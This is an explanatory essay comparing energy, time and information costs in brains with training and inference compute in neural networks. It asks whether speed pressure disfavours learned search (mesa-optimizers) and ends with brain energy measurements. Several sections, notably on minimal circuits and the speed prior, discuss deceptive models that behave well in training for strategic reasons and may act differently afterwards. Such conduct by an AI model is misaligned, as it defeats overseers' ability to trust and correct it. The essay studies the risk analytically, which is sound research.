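# Biological cost pressures and the training and inference compute of neural networks

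## What is being compared: costs in brains and costs in neural networks

Biological cost pressures are the limits on energy, time and genetic information under which brains evolved. Artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, have their own costs in arithmetic, waiting time and training data. The main reason to compare the two is to ask whether selection favours systems that store answers over systems that search for them when thinking uses limited resources. Human brains are a puzzling case because they evolved under all of those limits, yet people still plan by imagining the results of different actions. Whether human planning is evidence about neural networks depends on which cost in a brain corresponds to which cost in a network, and the correspondence is not obvious.

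### Two ways through a maze

Take a maze with 1,000 junctions, each forking left or right, where the way out passes 40 of them. A mouse or a program could get out with a memorised list of 40 turns. Such a list is a stored policy, meaning a set of responses or rules of thumb worked out in advance and applied without search. Alternatively the mouse or program could hold a map of the maze, trace the branches on it, predict where each one leads and keep the one that reaches the exit. That is search: computing an action at run time by generating candidates, predicting their results and comparing them. (Blundering into dead ends until the exit turns up isn't search in this sense, since nothing predicts the result before the move.)

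The list takes 40 bits, one per turn, and needs a single lookup at each junction. The route-finder might have to examine all 1,000 junctions before the first step. If its instructions take 2,000 bits (an invented figure, but the exact size doesn't matter much), the list is both shorter and faster for this one maze. The route-finder needs no new instructions for a new maze as long as it has the map, so beyond 50 such mazes it takes fewer bits than all the lists together, though it is still slower.

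Something also has to produce the list or the route-finder. The process that selects a learned system is called a base optimizer. Examples are natural selection and gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, or parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), to reduce its errors. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself runs a search guided by its own objective. Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who worried that the objective guiding the inner search might differ from the one that guided training. A route-finder that a programmer writes by hand also searches, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer because no base optimizer found it.

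Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, a mouse that runs a familiar maze without a mistake could be optimizing or following rules of thumb. An unfamiliar maze is a better test, though a mouse with enough rules of thumb might pass that too.

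The same paper uses evolution as an illustration. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains run their own searches, toward goals that differ from what evolution selects for. The authors call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

### The 2019 hypothesis

Description-length pressure is any influence that favours systems that can be specified in fewer bits. Speed pressure is any influence on selection or training that favours systems that use less time or computation per decision. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that penalising description length favours mesa-optimizers and that penalising running time disfavours them. The intuition for the second claim is that a time penalty favours doing the work in advance. Some theoretical work combines both pressures in a speed prior, a weighting over programs that penalises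 their length and running time. If the hypothesis is right, these two penalties have opposite effects on whether mesa-optimizers are favoured.

In the paper's own maze example, a base optimizer that searches for short programs might find a procedure that solves every maze after training on just one. This could happen if the route is long and complicated, because a general path-finding procedure then has a shorter description than the list of turns. With the invented figures above, the procedure would be shorter once the route passed more than 2,000 junctions.

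Brains evolved under both kinds of pressure, which makes human planning hard to interpret. We would expect brains to search if the limit on genetic information outweighed the limits on time and energy, but also if speed pressure has little effect on search. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know roughly how strong each pressure was and what it acted on.

### What a neural network pays for

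The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass and yields one token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rules of thumb that people still use: a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains that the forward pass takes 2 because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. This takes about 4 more FLOPs, twice as many as the forward pass, because it computes corrections for both the weights and the inputs. *ScAn-Bench*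 (2026), for example, uses the same factors to estimate training compute, the total number of FLOPs used to set a network's weights.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. For these, the rule counts only active parameters, the weights used in a given forward pass. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A forward pass therefore takes roughly 2 × 49 billion, or about 100 billion FLOPs, and the initial training run took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. A 10,000-token answer takes about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs, a ten-billionth of the compute used in that training run.

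The gap closes when usage is added up across all users. By the same arithmetic, running the model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed about 100 trillion tokens, three times the training set. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, described the industry's cumulative cost of running models as comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases higher.

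For the comparison with brains, it matters a lot that the number of FLOPs in a forward pass depends on how many weights are active, not on what they compute. A pass that compares several routes uses the same number of FLOPs as one that looks up a memorised turn. Searching within a single pass does take up capacity, because the weights and layers that do route-finding aren't available for anything else.

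Cutting the parameter count of an ordinary network, in which every weight is active, reduces both the compute needed to run it and the length of its description. Under the 2019 hypothesis, the lower compute pushes against search and the shorter description pushes towards it. Compute and description length are less closely tied in a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, stores about 33 times as many weights as it uses on a token.

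The rule of 2 leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the compute attention needs per token grows with the length of the text. For a standard network whose internal state at each token is 10,000 numbers wide, the formula in Kaplan and colleagues gives an increase of about 1% in compute per token at a context of 1,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes about eight times as much compute as everything else. DeepSeek-V4 avoids most of this added compute by compressing its attention. At a context of a million tokens, the Pro version needs 27% of the FLOPs per token that its predecessor did.

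FLOPs alone don't determine how long a network takes to answer. In Erdil's model of how companies serve these systems, a chip must read the weights from memory for each token it produces, and up to a point this takes as long for one user as for many. Serving users together therefore cuts the cost per answer without making anyone's answer faster. Spreading the network over more chips speeds up each token at first, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and beyond some number of chips each token gets slower.

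The number of layers also limits serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another before an output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it as the longest chain of simple operations between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so the bound is only 2.6 times higher with 27 times the parameters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth closely tracks the number of layers across most published models and has grown slowly in recent years. Designs that pass internal states back into the network without turning them into text could change this.

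For the maze, this means a network can follow many branches in parallel in one forward pass, but can extend them only a limited number of steps. To go further, it has to generate tokens and take them as input, and each token allows another pass through all the layers.

### Two kinds of token budget

People use "token budget" for both training tokens and reasoning tokens, but the two use compute at different times. Training tokens are the text a model learns from. Each one takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter, once, before anyone uses the model. Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes for its own use before it answers, and a developer or user can set a budget for them. Each one takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, and the model generates new ones every time someone asks a question.

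DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4's three modes by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with different penalties for the number of reasoning tokens. The company describes the fastest mode as answering from "habits or simple rules". That sounds much like a stored policy, but it is a description for users, not a finding about the network's internals. The penalties are a clear case of speed pressure, but they apply only to the written reasoning and leave the compute per forward pass unchanged.

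Storage and run-time computation can also partly substitute for each other. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters out of 284 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it does about as well as the Pro version on reasoning tasks when given a larger budget of reasoning tokens. It still does worse on knowledge. Before the final stages of training, Flash scored 30.1 on one test of factual recall, while Pro scored 55.2. This roughly fits the maze example, in which extra thinking can make up for not having stored the route, but not for lacking a map.

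### What a brain pays for

Energy is the most familiar biological cost. The fixed cost is the energy an animal uses whether or not it deliberates, and the marginal cost is the extra energy that deliberating uses. Only the marginal cost matters when deciding whether to deliberate on a given occasion, while the fixed cost matters to whether such a large brain is worth having at all. How the total divides between the two has to be measured. Reaction time is a separate cost, because a mouse that works out the perfect route after the cat has arrived gains nothing, however little energy it used.

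A genome holds far less information than the wiring of the brain it helps build. This limit on description length is called the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an information funnel and suggest that it may have favoured search, which takes less information to specify than a long list of inherited responses. They point out that ordinary training has no such funnel, because gradient descent sets each weight directly.

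An animal's brain is shaped by information from two sources, selection over generations and the animal's own experience. Changes from experience are called within-lifetime learning, and offspring do not inherit them. This complicates the argument from the genome, because the genomic bottleneck penalises inherited lists but not learned ones. A mouse that learns 40 turns stores them in its brain, not in its DNA. A small genome might therefore favour a good ability to learn routes, with no search involved.

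### Which of these does training resemble?

Published comparisons disagree about which biological process the training of a network resembles. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, match learning in the weights to genetic evolution. They match in-context learning, where a model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights, to the ways a single organism adjusts during its life. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead likens pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, to the slow build-up of knowledge in the cortex within one lifetime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He reasoned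 that networks start from random weights and need trillions of tokens, while people start with a partly wired brain and hear far fewer words.

Kotar and Tuckute (2025) try to repair the mismatch in *Model Connectomes*. Their network inherited a pattern of connections from an outer loop that stood in for evolution, then trained on 100 million tokens, which they regard as closer to human development. It did as well as or better than two matched control networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 330,000 times as many. If Amodei is right, that difference gives a sense of how much of evolution's role pretraining might be filling.

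Ku and colleagues also trained small networks to label handwritten characters, where each prompt included a labelled example of the character in question. A network could copy that label or rely on what its weights had stored. When the labels stayed the same throughout training, the networks mostly came to rely on their weights, much as evolution tends to fix a trait in a stable environment. But when the examples in the prompt were always correct, the networks kept copying even in a perfectly stable environment. Biologists would expect flexibility to disappear there, because maintaining it has a cost. Ku and colleagues suggest that this cost may be close to zero for a network, or that the stored solution was too hard to learn. The result doesn't test the 2019 hypothesis, because copying a label isn't search, but it does suggest that a cost can matter in biology and have no real counterpart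 in a network.

The table sets out the matches that seem most worth testing, with the main reason to doubt each.

| Biological quantity | Proposed counterpart in a network | Main doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spent whether or not the animal deliberates | Storing the weights and reading them from memory | Many users can share one network's weights; nobody shares a brain | Proposal to be tested |
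| Energy that deliberating adds | Reasoning tokens, at about 2 FLOPs per active parameter each | Search inside a single forward pass adds no FLOPs | Proposal to be tested |
| Reaction time | Serial depth multiplied by the number of tokens before the answer | Hardware and the grouping of users also change the waiting time | Proposal to be tested |
| Genome size | Length of the code that defines the network and its training; alternatively, parameter count | Gradient descent sets weights directly, and parameter count also affects running cost | Proposal to be tested |
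| Generations of selection | Training compute, especially in pretraining | Pretraining may be closer to learning within a lifetime | Proposal to be tested |
| Lifetime experience | Training tokens; alternatively, the contents of the prompt | Ku and colleagues and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* choose differently | Proposal to be tested |

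## Formal arguments about whether a time penalty removes search

The 2019 hypothesis that penalising running time disfavours mesa-optimizers began as an intuition about doing work in advance. In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model of when search is worth having, which they call a toy model with questionable assumptions. Its formula includes no penalty for running time, but it is simple enough that we can add one and see what changes.

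### When search pays

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one option out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. In each situation the learned system can apply x bits of search of its own, but finding a system that searches that well uses up f(x) of the base optimizer's bits. The base optimizer spends the rest, P − f(x), on tuning responses in advance, and has to spread this tuning over all N situations. Search at run time goes entirely into the situation at hand. The total for each situation is therefore

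(P − f(x))/N + x

and the base optimizer picks the x that makes this as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total. It also takes bits away from tuning, but each situation loses only 1/N of those bits. More search therefore increases the total as long as the base optimizer uses fewer than N bits to produce the next bit of search.

Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. The total is then 1,000/N + x(1 − 10/N), which grows with x only if N is greater than 10. A system that puts everything into search (x = 100) gets 100 bits per situation, regardless of the number of situations N. A system that never searches gets 200 bits per situation with 5 situations, but only 20 with 50.

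Games illustrate the range of N. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a base optimizer need not produce a searcher. In chess and Go, players constantly meet new positions, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best programs of the time included a hand-written tree search.

P has no effect on the threshold in this example. This is a bit surprising, because the paper also suggests that spending far more compute on training than on running favours heuristics. The two claims are consistent if the system has little time to search. With P = 100,000, N = 50 and a limit of 20 bits on x, search is still worthwhile, but it supplies only about 1% of the total.

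A start-up requirement changes the result more. Gradient descent works through small improvements, but a search algorithm may need many working parts before it helps at all. If the first bit of search requires an extra 500 bits from the base optimizer, the threshold in the original example rises from 10 situations to 20. Doubling P to 2,000 then lowers it to about 13, so in this case more training makes search more attractive.

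The most doubtful assumption is that no two situations share a policy. A single rule, such as keeping a hand on the left wall, gets a walker out of many mazes, so N can be far smaller than the number of mazes. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague for reasons like this.

### Adding a cost for thinking

The simplest extension of the model, which isn't in the paper, is to subtract a running cost of c for each bit of search. Here c measures energy or lost time in the same units as performance. The total becomes

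(P − f(x))/N + x − cx

and with f(x) = 10x, search now pays only if N is greater than 10/(1 − c). At c = 0.2 the threshold is 12.5 situations, at c = 0.5 it is 20, and at c = 0.9 it is 100. Once c reaches 1, search never pays, since each bit of it costs at least as much as it brings in.

So the penalty pushes in the direction that the 2019 hypothesis predicts, but a sufficiently varied environment can outweigh it unless c is 1 or more. However, a brute-force searcher, which tries candidates one after another, has to try twice as many for every extra bit, so a fixed penalty per bit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For an animal that thinks for twice as long, the added burden is not negligible.

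### The speed prior

The same logarithm appears in the speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) gives a version in which each program's weight is

2<sup>−length</sup> / running time

with length in bits and running time in steps. The probability of an output is proportional to the sum of these weights over all the programs that produce it. Taking logarithms turns the weight into a cost in bits: the length of the program plus log<sub>2</sub> of its running time. Running for twice as long costs exactly as much as being one bit longer.

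If a task's answer is one of 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities (about a million), storing the answer takes 20 bits. Trying every candidate, at one step each, takes 2<sup>20</sup> steps, which adds a time penalty of log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>20</sup>) = 20 bits. The search program also needs bits for its instructions, so storing the answer has the lower total when there is only one answer to find.

For a thousand such tasks, storing all the answers takes 20,000 bits. Running the search a thousand times takes about 2<sup>30</sup> steps, which count as 30 bits. If the searcher also needs 2,000 bits of instructions, like the route-finder in the maze example, its total is about 2,030 bits, roughly a tenth of what storage takes. The two totals are equal at around 100 tasks.

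A speed prior's time penalty is small even for very long computations. In the discussion under *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, one commenter estimated that there have been around 10<sup>36</sup> neuron firings in all of human history. A speed prior would add about 120 bits for that much computation, the same as for 15 characters of plain text.

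### The form of the penalty

The comparison changes if the penalty is linear in the number of candidates, with each candidate using a fixed amount of energy. The thousand searches then need about a billion units of energy, against 20,000 bits of storage, so search uses less energy only if storing one bit takes more energy than trying about 52,000 candidates. Adding tasks no longer favors search, because the energy needed for storage and for search both grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

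In the toy model, a linear penalty limits how much a system searches. Suppose each candidate tried reduces performance by a thousandth of a bit. The threshold stays almost exactly at 10 situations, since trying a handful of candidates reduces performance very little. But with 50 situations, the best searcher stops at about 1,150 candidates, or 10 bits. A penalty one-tenth as large adds only about 3 bits. A searcher that tried all 2<sup>20</sup> candidates would lose over 1,000 bits of performance to gain 16.

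A hard deadline, by contrast, penalizes only searches that run past it. If there is time to check 100,000 candidates, a search through 65,000 carries no penalty, but a search through a million doesn't finish.

| Form of the penalty | Cost of trying 2<sup>20</sup> candidates | Cost of trying twice as many | Effect in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as in the speed prior | 20 bits | 21 bits | Search needs more varied situations before it pays |
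| Linear, as with energy | About 1 million units | About 2 million units | Search pays at nearly the same N but stops after fewer candidates |
| Hard deadline | Nothing, or the whole benefit if time runs out | The same | No effect up to the limit, no search past it |

The energy that deliberating adds and the price of reasoning tokens are both closer to linear than logarithmic. A predator imposes a deadline, as does a network's fixed number of layers. A logarithmic cost can also arise physically if only waiting time matters and the hardware is parallel. A machine with about a million units could check 2<sup>20</sup> candidates at once, then compare them in pairs, keeping the better of each pair, and find the best after 20 rounds, though it would still use energy on every candidate.

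The effect of a time penalty also depends on whether it applies to average or maximum running time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of these arguments, describes Paul Colognese's case for penalising the average. If only the maximum is penalised, a system has spare time on every input easier than the hardest one, and it can use that time for any kind of reasoning.

### Demski's argument that search gains nothing

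Demski used the speed prior to argue that a searcher should never be more probable than a stored solution. He was concerned about "optimization daemons", an older name for mesa-optimizers with unwanted goals. He assumed that a system can be intelligent only by searching by brute force or by having built-in knowledge that shortens the search, with each bit of knowledge halving the time.

Under the speed prior, a system with no knowledge of a 20-bit answer tries 2<sup>20</sup> candidates, for a time penalty of 20 bits. A system with 8 bits of useful knowledge has a length penalty of 8 bits and tries 2<sup>12</sup> candidates, which adds a time penalty of 12 bits, for the same total. Storing the answer also has a penalty of 20 bits. No combination of knowledge and search has a lower total than storing the answer, so there is no reason to search.

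In the thousand-task example, Demski's tie holds if the searcher has to find the whole list of answers at once. A brute-force search would then have to consider 2<sup>20,000</sup> possible lists, which carries a time penalty of 20,000 bits, the same as the length of the list. But a searcher that can check each answer separately needs only about 2<sup>30</sup> tries in total. Search therefore has an advantage when a problem splits into parts that the searcher can solve one at a time, and problems in life mostly come one at a time.

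Demski called the argument "very fake" and raised doubts of his own. One was that a complex enough environment might require a general reasoner, because no compressed set of responses would do well. He also thought the dangerous case might be a kind of intelligence that doesn't look like search.

A commenter disputed the central assumption using Gaussian elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by combining them to eliminate one unknown at a time. For 1,000 unknowns that can each be 0 or 1, brute force has to consider 2<sup>1,000</sup> combinations. Elimination takes roughly a billion steps, or 30 bits in the speed prior, and its instructions stay the same length however many unknowns there are. So a small amount of built-in knowledge can save far more time than Demski's exchange rate allows. The commenter thought the assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known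 fast general method, but doubted that such problems are a good model of intelligence.

This seriously weakens the assumption, but it doesn't show that the speed prior favours search, because Gaussian elimination calculates the answer without generating or comparing candidates. A time penalty could favour methods like this over both stored answers and search.

Other replies addressed Demski's suggestion that people search well because their genes contain a large amount of advice. One commenter objected that the genome is too small to account for everything people have written. Another reply was that the advice might be a short learning algorithm. The commenter imagined a species that writes 20-gigabyte books containing only the letter "a". Such a book is very improbable as a random string, but a few bits of instructions are enough to produce it.

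A short learning algorithm gets most of its information from experience, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a limit on how much time that information can save. The paper notes that a solver with unlimited time needs no training data. To prove a theorem, for instance, it could check every possible proof until it found a valid one. Data are useful because they save time. The logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the data contain about the solution, so 20 bits of such information can make the search up to about a million times faster.

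Demski's exchange rate applies here too, except that the bits come from experience and do not lengthen the original program. This weakens the case for an animal inheriting either the answers or the advice.

### Minimal circuits

Some of the same researchers asked a simpler question that doesn't involve programs or a choice of exchange rate. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops) that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspected not. If a circuit predicts well because it has goals of its own and works out that good predictions serve them, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and predict directly.

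Christiano argued that this is hard to prove because a circuit's goals and its useful work might be so intertwined that no efficient procedure could separate them, even if a smaller circuit exists. He also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, since realistic training strongly favours simplicity as well as speed.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stronger conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If true, this would rule out learned search in those circuits, whatever the search's goal.

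Only three months later, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that penalising computation does not guarantee safety. Deceptive here refers to a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and may behave differently afterwards. Such a model has to spend extra time working out how to behave, which is why people had hoped that speed pressure would remove it. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed how large this extra cost might be.)

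Hubinger's argument starts with a collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". It assumes that the fastest way to do all of them is to train a small model on the spot and then run it, and that on one of the tasks this produces a deceptive model. Hubinger then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them. The smallest circuit for the combined task still has to contain the fast training procedure, which will still produce the deceptive model on the bad task. Speed pressure on the outer circuit favors finding a model quickly, but it doesn't favor finding a fast model.

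A commenter asked why the smallest circuit would train anything when it could contain the finished policies. Hubinger answered that a lookup table would probably be smaller at first but would be larger once there were enough tasks. Every gate adds to a circuit's size, including gates that a given input doesn't need. A table covering every 30-bit input has about a billion entries. By a standard result, a search that takes 1,000 steps fits into a circuit of very roughly a million gates, so the searching circuit is far smaller. A search that took a billion steps would have no such size advantage over the table.

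The commenter accepted that a lookup table would lose on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning on the spot. Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, or even assume that the circuit searches. It shows that two open questions, one about sets of tasks and one about single tasks, have the same answer. The argument therefore depends on the premise that learning is sometimes the fastest method. Hubinger's best example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. With enough different functions, following the slope downhill seems hard to beat.

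Circuit models are useful for comparing brains and networks because they count stored answers as part of the computation. A large store of answers also adds to the compute needed to run an ordinary network. This is less true of a mixture of experts, so minimal-circuit arguments for search apply less well to it.

### What gradient descent selects for

Training doesn't select for the smallest circuit. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that the case for mesa-optimizers relies on a notion of simplicity that ignores running time. Programmers often write a short search with a simple objective, but they do so because their own time costs more than the computer's.

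In Vendrov's illustration, gradient descent looks for the best approximate solution that a computation can reach with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search would use computation and memory that could otherwise run a better policy, and Vendrov doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions enough to make up for this. He expected it to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

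In the extended toy model, Vendrov's claim means that c is high. The network gains nothing by leaving part of its fixed budget unused, but each bit of search displaces heuristics that would also have helped. How high c is depends on how good those heuristics are. Vendrov made an exception for agents in randomised mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. He also allowed that evolution might be an exception, because of the genomic bottleneck.

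The researcher John Wentworth disagreed, partly over what counts as search. He defined search as any general method that takes a problem and returns a good plan, and considered trying out candidates an inefficient way of doing it. He argued that general-purpose tricks, such as breaking a problem into smaller ones, let search use much less computation than brute force. Vendrov replied that people solving a hard problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, and called this "not very search-like".

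Trying a few dozen possibilities is still a small amount of search. A linear cost would produce this pattern. In the toy model, it reduces the number of candidates without changing the threshold, and with good heuristics a few candidates can still give good results.

One commenter also argued that training tends to find simpler behaviours, even when nothing explicitly rewards simplicity, because more of the possible weight settings produce them. Vendrov answered that this depends on extra assumptions about the network, and that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. The main question is probably whether training strongly prefers short descriptions. If it does, training can produce search despite the computation search uses, and if it doesn't, Vendrov's argument is hard to rebut for a single forward pass.

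This argument has less force for models that write reasoning tokens, because 10,000 tokens allow 10,000 passes through the layers. Developers then choose the limit. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) describes how such choices create speed pressure. Standard gradient descent can't adjust how long a network runs, but if a developer with a fixed compute budget allows more computation per episode, fewer training episodes fit in the budget. In the toy model's terms, a larger x leaves a smaller P.

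### Memory between decisions

All of these penalties assume the system starts afresh each time. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, which reduces the effective penalty and favours mesa-optimizers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that if memory lasts between episodes, there may be no effective speed penalty left, because the time spent on a computation is spread over every later episode that uses the result.

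Suppose a system searches through 2<sup>20</sup> candidates once, remembers the answer and uses it 1,000 times. That averages about 1,000 candidates per use. Under a speed prior that counts average time, the penalty falls from 20 bits to about 10, while a linear penalty falls a thousandfold. But if every situation is new, the saved answer is useless and the full penalty applies each time.

Brains have memory of this kind. A mouse could work out a route while safe in its nest and run it from memory when a cat appears. Someone who timed only the escape would see a stored policy, even though search had produced it. Pressure to make each decision quickly may therefore have more effect on when an animal searches than on whether it searches.

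### Cheap goals

A time penalty can also change what a searcher aims for. Hubinger and colleagues say that the base optimizer can also do work in advance by choosing the searcher's goals. If natural selection had produced people who cared only about spreading their genes, they would have to work out from scratch that eating and avoiding injury help. In the paper's example, a child would need to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring directly about food and pain avoids that computation and leaves more time for planning.

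For this reason the paper calls a time penalty "a double-edged sword". The penalty may make mesa-optimizers less likely, but among those that do arise, it favours ones whose goals are quick to compute, even if those goals only roughly match what training rewarded. Such goals save more time in complicated environments, where the toy model also favours search.

People seem to search for ways to achieve goals that take little computation to evaluate. That would make sense if evolution penalised time without eliminating search, but a limit on description length would favour much the same goals. Early humans could feel hunger directly but couldn't learn about DNA from experience, so a goal of spreading genes would have needed a long built-in explanation. We therefore can't tell from human goals which pressure was stronger.

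### Does the brain resemble a speed prior?

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also reviews a more direct claim about brains that Hubinger made in 2022. Compared with a computer, a brain has a lot of memory close to where it computes, but each serial step is slow. It can therefore store information easily, but long chains of computation take it a long time. If we think of the brain's structure as a prior over the algorithms it can learn, that prior strongly favors fast ones.

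Hubinger offered this, with reservations, as one of several arguments for speed priors. Human brains show that a system biased toward speed can handle complex tasks, but he thought it very unclear how much that bias contributes compared with everything else about the brain. He was also unsure whether we should want the brain's prior without the hard-coded information that helps produce human values.

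The claim concerns what a brain can learn within a lifetime, since the genomic bottleneck limits how many responses can be inherited. If Hubinger is right about learned behavior, human planning is some evidence that search can survive fairly strong speed pressure. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the penalty in his account falls on serial computation. A brain that compares many options in parallel would avoid much of that penalty, though it would still use energy to compare them.

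## Energy measurements: does the brain pay for size or for thinking?

A brain that compares many options in parallel saves time but still uses energy on each comparison. If the comparisons use a lot of energy, human planning shows that search can persist under strong pressure to compute less. If they use very little, we can learn little about such pressure from human planning.

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews what neuroscientists know about how much energy the brain uses. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. It runs on about 17 watts. Goal-directed tasks raise its glucose consumption by only around 5% above the resting level. On these figures, the brain uses about 20 times as much energy at rest as a task adds, which suggests that our ancestors needed a lot of energy to maintain large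 brains and very little more to think with them. The strength of this conclusion depends on how accurate the 5% figure is and on what the brain is doing at rest.

### How to measure a brain's energy use

Cells run on ATP, a molecule that brain cells make mostly from glucose. Measuring ATP directly in a living person is highly invasive, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* explains, so researchers track glucose or oxygen instead.

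Researchers track glucose with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive molecule similar to glucose. Brain cells take it in and start to break it down but can't finish, so it builds up, and a scanner detects where. PET therefore measures how quickly cells begin to use glucose but not the later stages, which use oxygen and produce most of the ATP. Each injection gives only one average over about half an hour.

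Some researchers infuse the tracer continuously to follow changes within a scan, but they then have to estimate how the signal would have risen without the task. *Task-evoked deactivations* (Blazey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that errors in this estimate can produce false decreases of about 5%, which is as large as the effect in question.

Researchers calculate oxygen use from blood flow and the share of the blood's oxygen that the tissue takes up. Ordinary functional MRI is less direct because its signal, called BOLD, depends on the oxygen level of the blood, and stimulation raises blood flow more than oxygen use. According to Herculano-Houzel and Rothman (2022), in *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, flow to a region can double while oxygen use rises by only about 50%.

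A third method estimates the brain's energy use cell by cell. Neurons signal by letting charged particles through their membranes, then use energy to pump them back. Each molecule of ATP pumps out three sodium ions, so researchers can calculate how much ATP neurons use from their size, connections and firing rates. Attwell and Laughlin did this for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They estimated that 47% of the signalling energy is used for spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, and 34% on the receiving side of synapses, the connections between neurons.

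These budgets depend heavily on their assumptions. The 2001 budget assumed, based on the squid's giant nerve fibre, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In mammalian cortex the figure turned out to be 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculated the budget using the lower figure, and the share for spikes fell from 47% to 21%. Even the revised total, which includes a guess of 25% for cell upkeep, is only about 55% to 80% of the energy rat grey matter actually uses. Howarth and colleagues think the upkeep figure is the most likely reason for the gap.

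### How solid is the 5% figure?

Jamadar and colleagues took the 5% figure from earlier work. Marcus Raichle gave a similar one, "often less than 5%", in *The restless brain*, and traced the observation to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues more than 50 years earlier. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, also accept 5% as typical, but they found only a few studies that reported glucose use for the whole brain, and the results ranged from no significant change to an increase of about 10%. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* cites published estimates from 0.5% to 12%.

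At least one experiment falls well outside that range. Volkow, Fowler and colleagues (2008), in *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain*, scanned 23 healthy adults doing sums, adjusting the difficulty so that each person got about 80% right. Compared with looking at nature cards, the sums raised whole-brain glucose use by 21% on average. The increase varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval for the average runs from 10% to 32%, which is hard to reconcile with 5%.

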